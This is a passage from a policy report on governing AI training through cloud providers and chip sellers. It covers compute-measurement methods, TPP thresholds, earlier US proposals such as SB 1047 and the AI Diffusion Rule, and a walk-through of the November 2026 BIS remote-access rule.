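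A facility meter also picks up non-training jobs whose power use has a similar rhythm. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, power data alone can't separate AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation or financial modelling. Gargiulo and Kulp did separate AI from other work using only power data, but they took millions of readings a second from one chip.

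All three teams also tried to disguise training, and no detector caught every attempt. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier averaged 95.2 percent accuracy on disguises it had not been trained on.

### How many operations did the customer use?

Heim and colleagues call the next task compute accounting. For the simplest estimate, a provider multiplies the chip-hours on the invoice by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilisation rate, the share of peak speed that the customer achieves. For the developer with 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 60 days at 40 percent utilisation comes to about 2 × 10^25 operations. A more careful provider replaces the assumed 40 percent with a rate based on readings from the chips, such as how busy their cores were. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters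 inside the chip that could also supply the count.

The result is the customer's total, but the law's thresholds apply to individual models. The same invoice could cover one model trained for the whole 60 days, which would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25, or 20 small models of equal size that took about 10^24 each. The total therefore works best as an upper bound on the compute used for any one model. A provider can rule out every customer whose total is too small and classify the work of the few who remain.

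Such estimates are sensitive to their inputs. Heim and colleagues write that reaching 10^26 operations would take a customer around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. At the chip's 16-bit peak speed, those figures give about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. About 38,000 H100s would reach 10^26 in the same time, and a provider that screened only for clusters of 60,000 or more would miss them.

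### What 12 million TPP can train

The November 2026 rule avoids this problem by limiting capacity. According to National Law Review, the rule's threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP applies to a single data center or to linked data centers that share computing resources or workloads. An H100's TPP is 15,824 (its peak of 989 trillion operations per second multiplied by 16 bits), so it takes 759 H100s to exceed the threshold.

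Together, 758 H100s have a peak speed of about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation they perform 3 × 10^17. They would need about 386 days to reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and about 10.6 years to reach 10^26, the threshold in California and New York.

The type of chip hardly affects this result because TPP already includes speed. Any cluster of 12 million TPP has about the same peak speed on 16-bit numbers, whether it consists of many slow chips or a few fast ones. Utilisation matters more. At the 34 percent that Heim and colleagues assume, the times rise to about 454 days and 12.4 years. Numerical precision matters most. An H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but its TPP stays the same, so a developer that could train entirely in 8 bits at 40 percent utilisation would need only 193 days and 5.3 years.

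On any of these assumptions, a customer at the capacity threshold is far from the frontier. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is more than 130 times as large. If the US government wanted only to keep a customer from reaching 10^26 operations within a year, it could set the threshold at about 127 million TPP, or roughly 8,000 H100s. At 12 million TPP, the rule also covers companies that train much smaller models or only run finished models for their users.

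The low number makes sense if the government doubts that it can find out later what the chips did. A provider can apply a capacity threshold on the day of the order, without estimating utilisation. But a capacity threshold doesn't account for how long the customer keeps the chips or what it uses them for. A customer that keeps 750 chips for 13 months can pass the EU's training threshold without exceeding the American capacity threshold, while a customer with 800 chips exceeds the American threshold even if it returns them after a week.

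The rule does consider purpose to some extent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use. A chip count can't show whether a customer qualifies, so the provider has to accept the customer's word or classify the workload. The classifiers described above learned to separate training from other work, which doesn't identify exempt workloads because recommender systems have to be trained too.

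### Why one provider's count can fall short

Large developers rent from several cloud companies. If three of them each supply 4 × 10^25 operations toward one model, the model has passed 10^26, but the customer is still below the threshold at each provider. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report usage in a standard format, so that someone can add up the totals, and record how fast a customer is computing as well as how much it has used. A provider would have reason to question a customer whose rate would take it past the threshold in a few months, even if its total at that provider is still low. But no single provider can add up the totals, so either a regulator has to do it or the providers must share information about their customers with each other, which raises competition problems.

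Some computing, such as fine-tuning done months later on other machines, never appears as part of a large training run. A customer can also start from a model that another company has published. If the customer downloads a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own, the total is above 10^26, but the customer's cloud provider has metered less than a fifth of it.

Developers can also make a finished model more useful for difficult tasks, including dangerous ones, by letting it work longer on each question. This adds nothing to the model's training total. The provider can meter this computing but can't tell from the meters whether the customer is giving long, careful answers to a few people or short ones to many, although a capacity threshold at least limits both.

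### How quickly thresholds lose their meaning

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, close to the nine months cited earlier. The 95 percent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, which compounds to a very wide range over three years. The table starts from an ability that takes 10^26 operations today, which a cluster of 12 million TPP would need 10.6 years to perform.

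| If the computing needed halves every | Operations needed in three years | Time on a 12 million TPP cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 7 × 10^23 | 26 days |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 | 171 days |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 650 days |

In the slowest case, the model would still be above the EU's threshold. In the other two, it would be below every current legal threshold, and a customer could train it within six months without exceeding the American capacity limit.

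Researchers also disagree about whether a single rate of progress applies to everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traces most of the past gains to a few changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, and concludes that progress for small models has been much slower than earlier estimates implied. If this is right, the table overstates how quickly small clusters will gain capability, and a low capacity threshold will stay effective for longer than the halving times suggest. However, Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. Practical abilities such as hacking also depend on later training and on the tools around the model, so the compute needed for them could fall faster than the table implies.

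The periodic threshold revisions that Egan and Heim proposed are easy for a provider to implement, because it only has to enter a new number in its billing system. Choosing that number is harder for the regulator, because a threshold low enough to catch next year's more compute-efficient training runs will also catch many more customers who pose no risk. To decide where to set it, the regulator needs evidence about what models can do, which providers don't have.

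### Capability and the clearance check

Two developers can rent identical clusters for the same two months and end up with very different models because one had better data or methods. Their invoices would match, and their power traces might too. To find out whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, a tester has to give it hacking tasks and grade the results. A provider could do this after the model's release, like any other user, but by then it is too late to refuse to host the training.

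A cloud provider also cannot confirm that somebody else ran the tests unless it sees the customer's code or data. Confidential computing might offer a way around this. It uses a protected area of the chip to let the customer prove a single fact about its work, such as that it ran a certain test and got a certain score, while keeping the rest hidden. Nobody has yet fully validated such a system in commercial use.

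A provider can still help enforce a capability threshold if someone else measures the model's capabilities. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider could withhold large amounts of computing until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained the necessary approval. Suppose the law requires clearance for any cluster above a certain size. The developer applies to the regulator, or to a testing company the regulator has accredited. The tester examines the developer's latest model and its safeguards, and the regulator enters the result in a register. When the developer orders a large cluster, the provider verifies the developer's identity, checks the register, and either opens the account or declines the order. If the regulator later withdraws the clearance, it tells the provider to close the account.

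In this arrangement, the provider does not judge the model. It acts as what Kraakman calls a bouncer, applying a simple check before granting access. The burden of detection, a concern in Kraakman's theory, shifts to the tester. A provider that competes with the developer also finds it harder to refuse service on a pretext, because the register shows whether the developer is cleared.

The main weakness is timing, because the provider has to decide before training starts, when there is no model to test. The regulator could base its clearance on the developer's previous model and its plans for the next one, but it would be forecasting capabilities, which sometimes improve in jumps. A second check could test the finished model after training, when the developer needs a large cluster to offer it to the public. This check can delay a large public launch, but it can't prevent theft of the weights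 or use on a small cluster inside the company.

The clearance also applies to a customer rather than a model, because the provider can't tell which model is running. A developer could obtain a cluster for a cleared model and then use it to run one that failed its tests. Heim and colleagues say that providers can easily cut off an account today, but can't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Unless confidential computing lets them do so without that access, the regulator has to inspect the developer or rely on the developer's fear of losing its whole account.

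The scheme also depends on how well its testers work. Slow testing delays lawful developers, and if the testers are careless, the provider will open an account it should have refused and have an official record to justify doing so.

### The costs of looking closer

Each additional kind of evidence gives a regulator more information but also exposes more of the customer's business. Chip-hours expose the least because the provider already has that data, but even they can reveal to a rival that the customer has a new model.

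Rahman and Tajdari describe their basic chip readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no code, data or weights. Heim and colleagues are a little more cautious and note that some technical records could reveal details of a customer's data.

Finer measurements carry a more serious risk. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models, and that some have reconstructed users' text from the way a model routes its work internally. A company that installed probes to check for training might collect data that an expert could use to steal the model. Coarser recordings may reduce this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the number of readings per second by a factor of 256, so a regulator could order coarser recordings and still learn whether the chip was training. However,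 they did not test whether this also protects the model.

It also matters who does the monitoring. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report on foreign customers' training practices. Fist asked at the time whether a French AI lab would want its American supplier, often a direct competitor, to track what kinds of models it was developing. Foreign developers with that worry could move to a provider outside the regulator's reach, and the regulator would then lose their billing records too.

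Heim and colleagues propose that providers give regulators summary figures on request and keep detailed records confidential unless an investigation or court case requires them. The provider would still hold the detailed records, so a developer that competes with its provider would need them kept from the provider's AI staff. Search and privacy law also affects how much data a government may have a private firm collect.

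## How did earlier US attempts to enlist suppliers fare?

### Identity checks for cloud customers

On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. The order addressed hacking rather than AI. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, launching attacks from them and moving on before investigators could obtain the records, and the government wanted to identify them.

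The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose a rule, but the department took three years. In the meantime, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 widened the task by also calling for cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Until Commerce wrote its own technical criteria, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster, housed in one data center, that could perform 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s.

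Commerce published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. Every American provider of rented computing would need a written program for verifying its foreign customers' identities, using details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. The provider would certify the program to Commerce every year and require its foreign resellers to run one too. Commerce could exempt a provider from these requirements if it had an approved program against abuse of its servers. When a foreign customer trained a large model, the provider would have 15 days to report it. After making certain findings, Commerce could also order "special measures", which would restrict or ban accounts from a particular country or customer.

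The emergency-powers law behind the 2021 order set the penalties. A civil violation could cost about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

The proposal's identity checks and training reports fitted together badly. A hacker may need only one cheap server, so the identity checks had no minimum and applied even to free trials. Egan and Heim had wanted to check only customers above a compute threshold, which would have exempted nearly all accounts. The training reports did depend on a threshold, but the proposed rule left the technical details for Commerce to settle later, so companies had to comment on the reporting duty without knowing exactly which customers would trigger it.

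Cloud companies and their trade groups objected in their comments that a provider would have to check all its customers, Americans included, to find out which ones are foreign. They also said that customers abroad might move to suppliers that asked fewer questions, that the data collection could conflict with foreign privacy law, and that providers often couldn't tell whether a customer was training a model. The last objection was accurate for the technology in 2024. The objection about checking everyone was also strong, but it applied to the part of the rule aimed at hackers. Checking only customers with tens of thousands of chips would involve few customers.

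Commerce had not issued a final rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order that called for the training reports. He did not revoke the 2021 order, so the identity checks kept their legal basis, but the proposal appears to have gone no further.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. Most of it applied to developers, but one section covered operators of "computing clusters", which the bill defined using the same speed threshold as the Biden order, 10^20 operations per second. An operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train.

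At that point the operator had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the cluster for, and assess whether it intended to train a covered model. The operator had to repeat these steps before each use by a returning customer. It also had to log the internet addresses from which the customer managed the machines, keep its records for seven years and show them to the Attorney General on request. Finally, it had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

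These duties were easier to apply than the federal ones. They covered both Americans and foreigners, so the operator didn't need to sort customers by nationality. They also depended on how much computing a customer used, which a provider can work out from its billing records, and only a handful of customers would have used enough to trigger them. The shutdown duty was incomplete because the bill required the operator to build the switch but did not say when to use it. A cloud company that suspected a customer of training a dangerous model would have had to decide whether to cut off one of its largest accounts, and the customer would probably have sued if the company was wrong.

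Operators would have faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. By the bill's definition, a 10^26 training run costs more than $100 million, so the fine for a single violation would have been at most a thousandth of the sale.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it targeted models based on size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not separately object to the duties on cluster operators, and most of the public debate had been about developers' obligations. The next year Wiener introduced SB 53, which left out the section on cluster operators and became law.

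### The Senate bill of December 2024

Five senators, led by Mitt Romney, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) on 19 December 2024. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most capable models before release. Developers would have had to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The office could have forbidden a release, and anyone who knowingly defied the ban would have faced up to ten years in prison.

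The bill gave suppliers a supporting role. The owner of a "covered data center" only had to tell the office where it was and who owned it. Chip sellers and cloud providers had to follow know-your-customer standards when dealing with foreign persons. At a minimum, they had to collect the customer's name, its internet address, the place where it would use the product and its beneficial owners, and report customers or transactions that could threaten national security. The bill did not require them to turn anyone away. Failure to comply could cost a supplier or developer up to $1 million a day.

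The bill's definition of a covered data center would have caused problems. The threshold was again 10^20 operations per second, but the bill did not specify the numerical precision. A data center would reach the threshold with about 101,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers, but with only about 51,000 using 8-bit numbers. One with 50,000 H100s would fall below it either way, so the office would have had no record of it, even though it could train a model using 10^26 operations in about 59 days at 40 percent utilisation.

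The definition of a covered chip was too broad. It included integrated circuits from two categories of the export control list, one of which, 3A001, contains analog-to-digital converters and microwave amplifiers that have no particular connection with AI. There was no minimum order size, so a firm that sold one such part abroad would have had to find out who owned the buyer.

The definition of a foreign person was too narrow. It treated any entity organised under American law as a US person, so a Chinese company could have avoided the checks by renting through an American subsidiary.

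The senators introduced the bill fifteen days before that Congress ended. It expired in the Commerce Committee, and Romney retired from the Senate at the same time.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most detailed attempt was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, and set out who could avoid the requirement and on what terms.

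Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could buy chips almost freely once they had signed a certificate. The existing near-ban stayed in place for China, Russia and other embargoed countries. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states, fell into a middle group for which BIS rationed chips by TPP.

| Limit for the middle group | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
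|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The low-volume exception was for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. The annual limit was about 1,700 H100s, which at 40 percent utilisation would take about 4.7 years to perform 10^26 operations. The buyer certified to the exporter that its purchases from all suppliers were still under the limit, and the exporter passed the certificate to BIS within 30 days. Exporters couldn't see each other's shipments, but BIS could add up the certificates. The exception did not cover sales through distributors, so BIS did not have to rely on resellers' claims as well.

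Larger orders needed a licence and counted against the country's allocation. BIS would normally approve them until the allocation ran out and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave the United States satisfactory security assurances could have its allocation doubled.

A data center company that wanted more could apply to become a validated end user, a buyer that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had vetted in advance. Companies from the allied group could apply for a universal status that covered data centers in most of the world, if they kept at least 75 percent of their AI computing power within that group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Other companies could apply for a national status, country by country, if their government had an arrangement with Washington, and their chips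 did not count against the country allocation. According to BIS, the ceilings for national status would keep each company about a year behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

In return, the operator took on much of the government's monitoring. It had to report twice a year on the chips in each facility, including any it had lost, moved or resold, and keep records for five years. An accredited assessor had to certify every year that the operator met a demanding federal security standard. The operator could not have ties to the militaries or intelligence services of the embargoed countries and had to remove certain Chinese equipment from its supply chain. Operators with national status also had to give BIS a list of their current customers.

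One condition required validated operators to enforce a limit on their customers' training. Without permission from BIS, an operator could not let a company from outside the allied group use its machines to train a model above 10^26 operations, unless the model's weights were public. The operator could still run finished models for such customers. It therefore had to know where each large customer was headquartered, and it would have needed workload classification to tell whether the customer was training a model or only running one.

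The rule also expected American cloud providers to ask whether a customer meant to send a model's weights abroad if the customer had a parent company outside the allied group and had trained the model above the threshold. A provider that did not ask risked a charge of aiding an illegal export. This covered the American subsidiaries that the Senate bill had left out.

A validated operator that broke its conditions could lose its status, and with it easy access to new chips. For a growing data center company, that could have mattered more than a fine. But revocation alone would not have removed the chips already installed, so the threat would have weakened once a company had what it needed. Wilful violations also carried the usual criminal penalties for export offences, a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

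BIS estimated that the added paperwork would come to 800 submissions. These would take at most 1,200 hours in total, a trivial amount for the industry, since BIS allowed no more than an hour and a half for any of the forms. But the estimate covered only the forms, and the main expense would have been guards, audits and replacement equipment.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The Commerce Department argued that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. BIS also cited damage to relations with countries given "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).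 Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) describes considerable pushback from allied governments and leaders of the American AI industry, but Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) notes that some AI companies publicly supported the rule.

BIS replaced the allocations with warnings. In one, described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS told suppliers to treat it as a red flag if a cloud company would use their chips to train AI models for firms headquartered in China or another embargoed country, because the models might serve weapons programs or military intelligence. The warning, as described there, set no computing threshold, so suppliers had to judge for themselves how much computing warranted concern.

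The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the remote access rule of November 2026 removed it. According to the new rule's text, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", so nobody can say whether the validated operators would have kept to the training limit.

### Customer screening as the price of a sale

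The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. It sets many conditions, including screening by the Chinese buyer.

The exporter has to send BIS a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and physical security. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must confirm that the buyer will keep military users and other barred parties off the chips. The buyer must not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees. The exporter also has to list every intended remote user that is in China, Russia or six other places, or has a parent company there. For a Chinese cloud company, that is likely to be most of its customers. Customers come and go every week, and the certification doesn't require the exporter to keep the list current, although BIS could add that requirement to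 an individual licence.

A company's total exports of a chip to China, measured in TPP, also may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers since the chip went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s in the United States, it could send up to 200,000 to China. Nvidia can apply this limit from its own sales records without learning anything about its customers' work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was much stricter about checking the chips than about checking the buyer's screening of its customers. An American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter says, but no outside party has to test whether the screening works. BIS has committed to routinely confirming the relevant parts of what exporters certify, by any method it thinks appropriate. To confirm the screening,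 it would have to examine the conduct of a company in China, where American inspectors can't visit companies at will.

An exporter that doesn't provide the certification again faces a presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to bring in 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That can't be enough time to document a foreign company's customers, security and procedures, so either the estimate is badly wrong or BIS expected brief answers.

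### Where delegation stalled

The two attempts that got furthest ended for political reasons. California's SB 1047 passed both houses of the legislature before the governor vetoed it. The Diffusion Rule was a published regulation, with its numbers, forms and deadlines settled, when a new administration dropped it. Neither the governor nor the administration singled out the suppliers' duties as unworkable. The Diffusion Rule was especially vulnerable because it rationed chips to friendly countries, whose governments could complain directly to Washington.

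The plan to make cloud providers verify their customers' identities had stalled well before the change of president. The Commerce Department spent three years on a rule aimed at hackers, then extended it to AI training, and still had not decided which models it covered. A narrower rule for very large customers would have needed fewer definitions and met less resistance. California's SB 1047 came close to being such a rule.

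Suppliers seem more willing to screen customers to gain a new market than to keep one they already have. Nearly every complaint mentioned cost, but cost doesn't explain the pattern well. The January 2026 rule demands a lot from chip companies, but they have a reason to accept it because they would probably make no sale without the certification. The Diffusion Rule offered validated operators a similar bargain, but many companies in the middle group could already buy chips without a licence, so it looked like a loss to them.

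Legal authority limited all of the federal measures except the Senate bill. The 2021 order drew on emergency powers against foreign threats, so it covered only foreign customers. Export control law deals mainly with goods, software and technology that cross a border, and it is poorly suited to the rental of computing time. BIS had advised that "the service of providing computational capacity" was outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The Diffusion Rule avoided the problem by requiring operators to accept limits on their cloud business in order to obtain the hardware, a method that works only while BIS can withhold chips.

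## How does the US rule of November 2026 work through chip sellers and data centers?

BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 19 November 2026, and the rule took effect the same day. It is an interim final rule, so companies must already comply, although BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. It mainly adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of civilian goods and technology that can also have military uses. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it.

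From late 2023, a company headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, even for use in a third country, but it could apparently still rent them there. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of these chips as data centers in the region began selling computing power to Chinese customers. A Chinese company could also obtain smuggled chips, or design its own and have a foundry outside China make them. The rule addresses all three routes, and the new section deals with renting.

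### What triggers a licence

Under section 744.24, a company needs a licence to export an advanced AI chip, or a server containing one, if it knows that the hardware is going to a data center that is giving, or is about to give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The same applies to anyone who re-exports the hardware from one foreign country to another or transfers it within one. No general licence exception is available, but BIS will consider applications case by case.

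A company is restricted if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cambodia, Lebanon and Nicaragua. The location of the customer's own office doesn't matter. A Singapore company with a parent in Shanghai is restricted, but the Shanghai subsidiary of a German company is not restricted under this test.

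The rule applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States. National Law Review points out that chips installed in an American data center have not been exported, because they never left the country, and that the rule's text does not cover computing power rented from there. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 chips in Virginia without triggering the new section, but renting them in Norway would trigger it. With the identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, an American provider would at least have known who such a customer was, but the department never finalized them.

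The threshold is low for current hardware. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips exceed it, as do four of its GB300 racks. About 760 H100s also exceed it, and they draw only about half a megawatt at full power, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. By comparison, BIS told exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

Only access for restricted companies counts toward the 12 million, so a data center with 100,000 chips and no restricted customers is outside the section. But if a data center passes the threshold, the wording covers every advanced chip shipped to it. A seller would appear to need a licence to ship one more server there, even if only a local hospital will ever use it.

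An operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's access over several buildings, because the rule also counts access across "linked data centers". These are facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Large cloud companies build their networks to work this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest. That would reduce flexibility, and the sites would still count as linked unless they stopped working as a single system.

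Assembling a product abroad doesn't avoid the rule either. American export controls often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. Resellers cannot use this exemption for a server with covered American chips if they know of the restricted use. The rule also keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to some advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

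### The customer's customer

The rule can apply even if a restricted company has no account with the data center. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule's preamble describes three such cases: the data center's customer may train AI models for a restricted company, take part in training them, or provide models to it. The rule calls these "Super Intelligence" models, using the current administration's term for AI.

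The first two cases are fairly easy. If a Japanese AI lab rents 600 B200s to train a model for a client in Beijing, the client benefits from all 600 chips, and the lab is little more than a broker. Providing models is harder to measure. Suppose the lab rents 10,000 chips to run a public chatbot, and one of its business subscribers is a Chinese company. The subscriber's questions might occupy a handful of chips at any moment, spread over the whole cluster. If only that handful counts, the lab is far below the threshold, but if the whole cluster counts because it provides the model, a single Chinese subscriber puts the data center over the threshold. Counting only the handful fits the phrase "access to" better, but an operator would need usage figures from the lab to rely on that reading.

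A cloud provider's meters can't reveal any of these cases, because they record only the direct customer's use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer therefore expects data centers to rewrite their contracts to make customers disclose more about whom they serve. The customers may then have to make similar changes to their own terms of service.

### How the duty passes down the chain

The licence requirement depends on the seller's knowledge, which under American export rules includes awareness that something is highly probable. A note in section 744.24 removes most of the advantage a seller would ordinarily gain by asking few questions. To show that it lacked knowledge, a seller should obtain enough information about the foreign data center's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether people or companies in Macau or the embargoed countries directly or indirectly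 own or control any customer.

The required ownership check therefore covers more than the licence test. A Singapore company whose largest shareholder is a Chinese fund may have no Chinese parent, so serving it may not require a licence, but the data center still has to identify the fund. National Law Review reports that BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. The ownership check gives the seller a chance to notice a company that has recently moved its headquarters only on paper.

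If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the rule treats this as a red flag that the seller must resolve before going ahead. If the seller ships without resolving it, the rule presumes that the seller knew about the restricted use, so an American company's sale can be unlawful because a foreign company didn't provide information. This is stricter than the proposals discussed earlier for cloud companies, which mostly asked them to record or report what they found.

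When a seller ships covered hardware without a licence, it must tell the recipient that switching to the restricted use later will require permission from BIS, according to National Law Review. It must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. After being told this, the recipient can't plausibly claim that it didn't know about the rule.

After delivery, the data center operator holding the chips becomes responsible for them. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a restricted use as a transfer within the country, even if the chips stay where they are. The operator then needs the licence, even if it had no part in the original import. WilmerHale notes that operators headquartered in the United States are not exempt.

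### One sale, from the seller to the renter

Suppose that in January 2027 a server maker in California agrees to sell a neocloud in Osaka 250 servers, each with eight B200 chips. Exporting the chips to Japan doesn't by itself require a licence. The 2,000 chips have a combined TPP of 72 million, six times the threshold, but the size of the order doesn't matter until the seller knows who will rent the chips.

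Before shipping, the seller asks the neocloud how it screens its customers. The neocloud sends its procedures and discloses that a software company registered in Singapore, whose parent is in Shanghai, wants to rent 400 of the chips. Because 400 chips come to 14.4 million TPP, the seller has knowledge of a restricted use and must obtain a licence before it ships. On the wording quoted above, it needs a licence for the whole order, including the 1,600 chips intended for other customers. The neocloud could avoid this by renting at most 333 chips to the software company, a total of just under 12 million TPP, as long as no other restricted company uses its machines.

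The neocloud might instead refuse to answer, perhaps because its contracts promise customers confidentiality. The seller then has a red flag, which it can try to resolve, for example by getting the customers' permission to see their ownership records. Otherwise, it has to apply for a licence or give up the sale.

Suppose the neocloud turns away the software company and signs up a Korean game studio for 500 chips and a Japanese AI lab for 600. It checks for restricted owners and finds none. The seller files the evidence, gives the neocloud the required warning about later changes, and ships without a licence.

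In June, a company in Shenzhen buys the game studio. The chips haven't moved and the neocloud hasn't signed a new contract, but the studio, which has access to 18 million TPP, now has an ultimate parent in China. This appears to be a change to a restricted use, so the neocloud would have to obtain a licence or cut the studio's access to 333 chips. The seller's January sale remains lawful because its legality depends on what the seller knew at the time, but the seller will need new answers before it delivers more servers.

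The studio doesn't need a licence, because only those who possess or supply the hardware need one. Its duties come from its contract. A careful neocloud would have required the studio to give notice of any change of ownership, and reserved the right to cut the studio's capacity if the notice arrived late or not at all.

In September, the Japanese AI lab accepts a contract to train a model for a Beijing firm. The neocloud's records still show a Japanese customer with Japanese owners. If the neocloud learns of the contract, it must treat the chips used for that work as computing power for a Chinese company, but it probably won't learn of the contract unless the lab discloses it. The neocloud could use the classifiers described earlier to detect training, but it would discover only that an AI lab was training a model, not whom the model was for.

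The seller checks the neocloud's procedures, the neocloud checks its customers' owners and business, and BIS decides on any licence. None of them has to measure operations or test what a model can do. Each step relies on the honesty of the next company down, and BIS has direct access to few of the facts. Its strongest leverage over the neocloud is the neocloud's desire to buy more chips.

### The older rule and its 50 percent test

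Besides the new section, an older licence requirement can also apply to rented computing power. In November 2023, BIS began requiring licences to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed country. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still covered such companies' foreign subsidiaries. Many exporters had been unsure whether it did after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

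BIS now says that the 2023 requirement also covers rentals in which the restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center, meaning that it uses more than half of the total computing power. A rental can meet this test without reaching the new threshold of 12 million TPP, or exceed the threshold without meeting this test. A Chinese customer that rents 300 of the 400 H100s in a small data center is the primary user, but it uses under 5 million TPP. A customer that rents 1,000 of the 100,000 H100s in a large data center exceeds 12 million TPP, but it uses only 1 percent of the computing power.

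| Licence requirement | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| New section 744.24 | Restricted companies get access to more than 12 million TPP |
| Section 744.23 of 2023, as BIS reads it | A restricted company buys the chips or uses more than half of a data center's computing |
| New requirement for five countries | The hardware is going to, or changing hands in, one of those countries |

BIS treats its reading of the 2023 requirement as having applied all along, and has told companies that violated the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments significant but contestable, and National Law Review is openly sarcastic about the idea that such rentals had been illegal since 2023.

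BIS's conduct makes the claim harder to accept. If the agency had believed in May 2025 that hardware for a data center serving mainly one Chinese company already needed a licence, it would probably have said so prominently in its red-flag warning about AI training for Chinese companies. The warning might still have been useful for smaller customers, so this doesn't settle the question. But an operator who read the official guidance in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that renting to a Chinese customer was risky but lawful.

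### The recommender exception and individual letters

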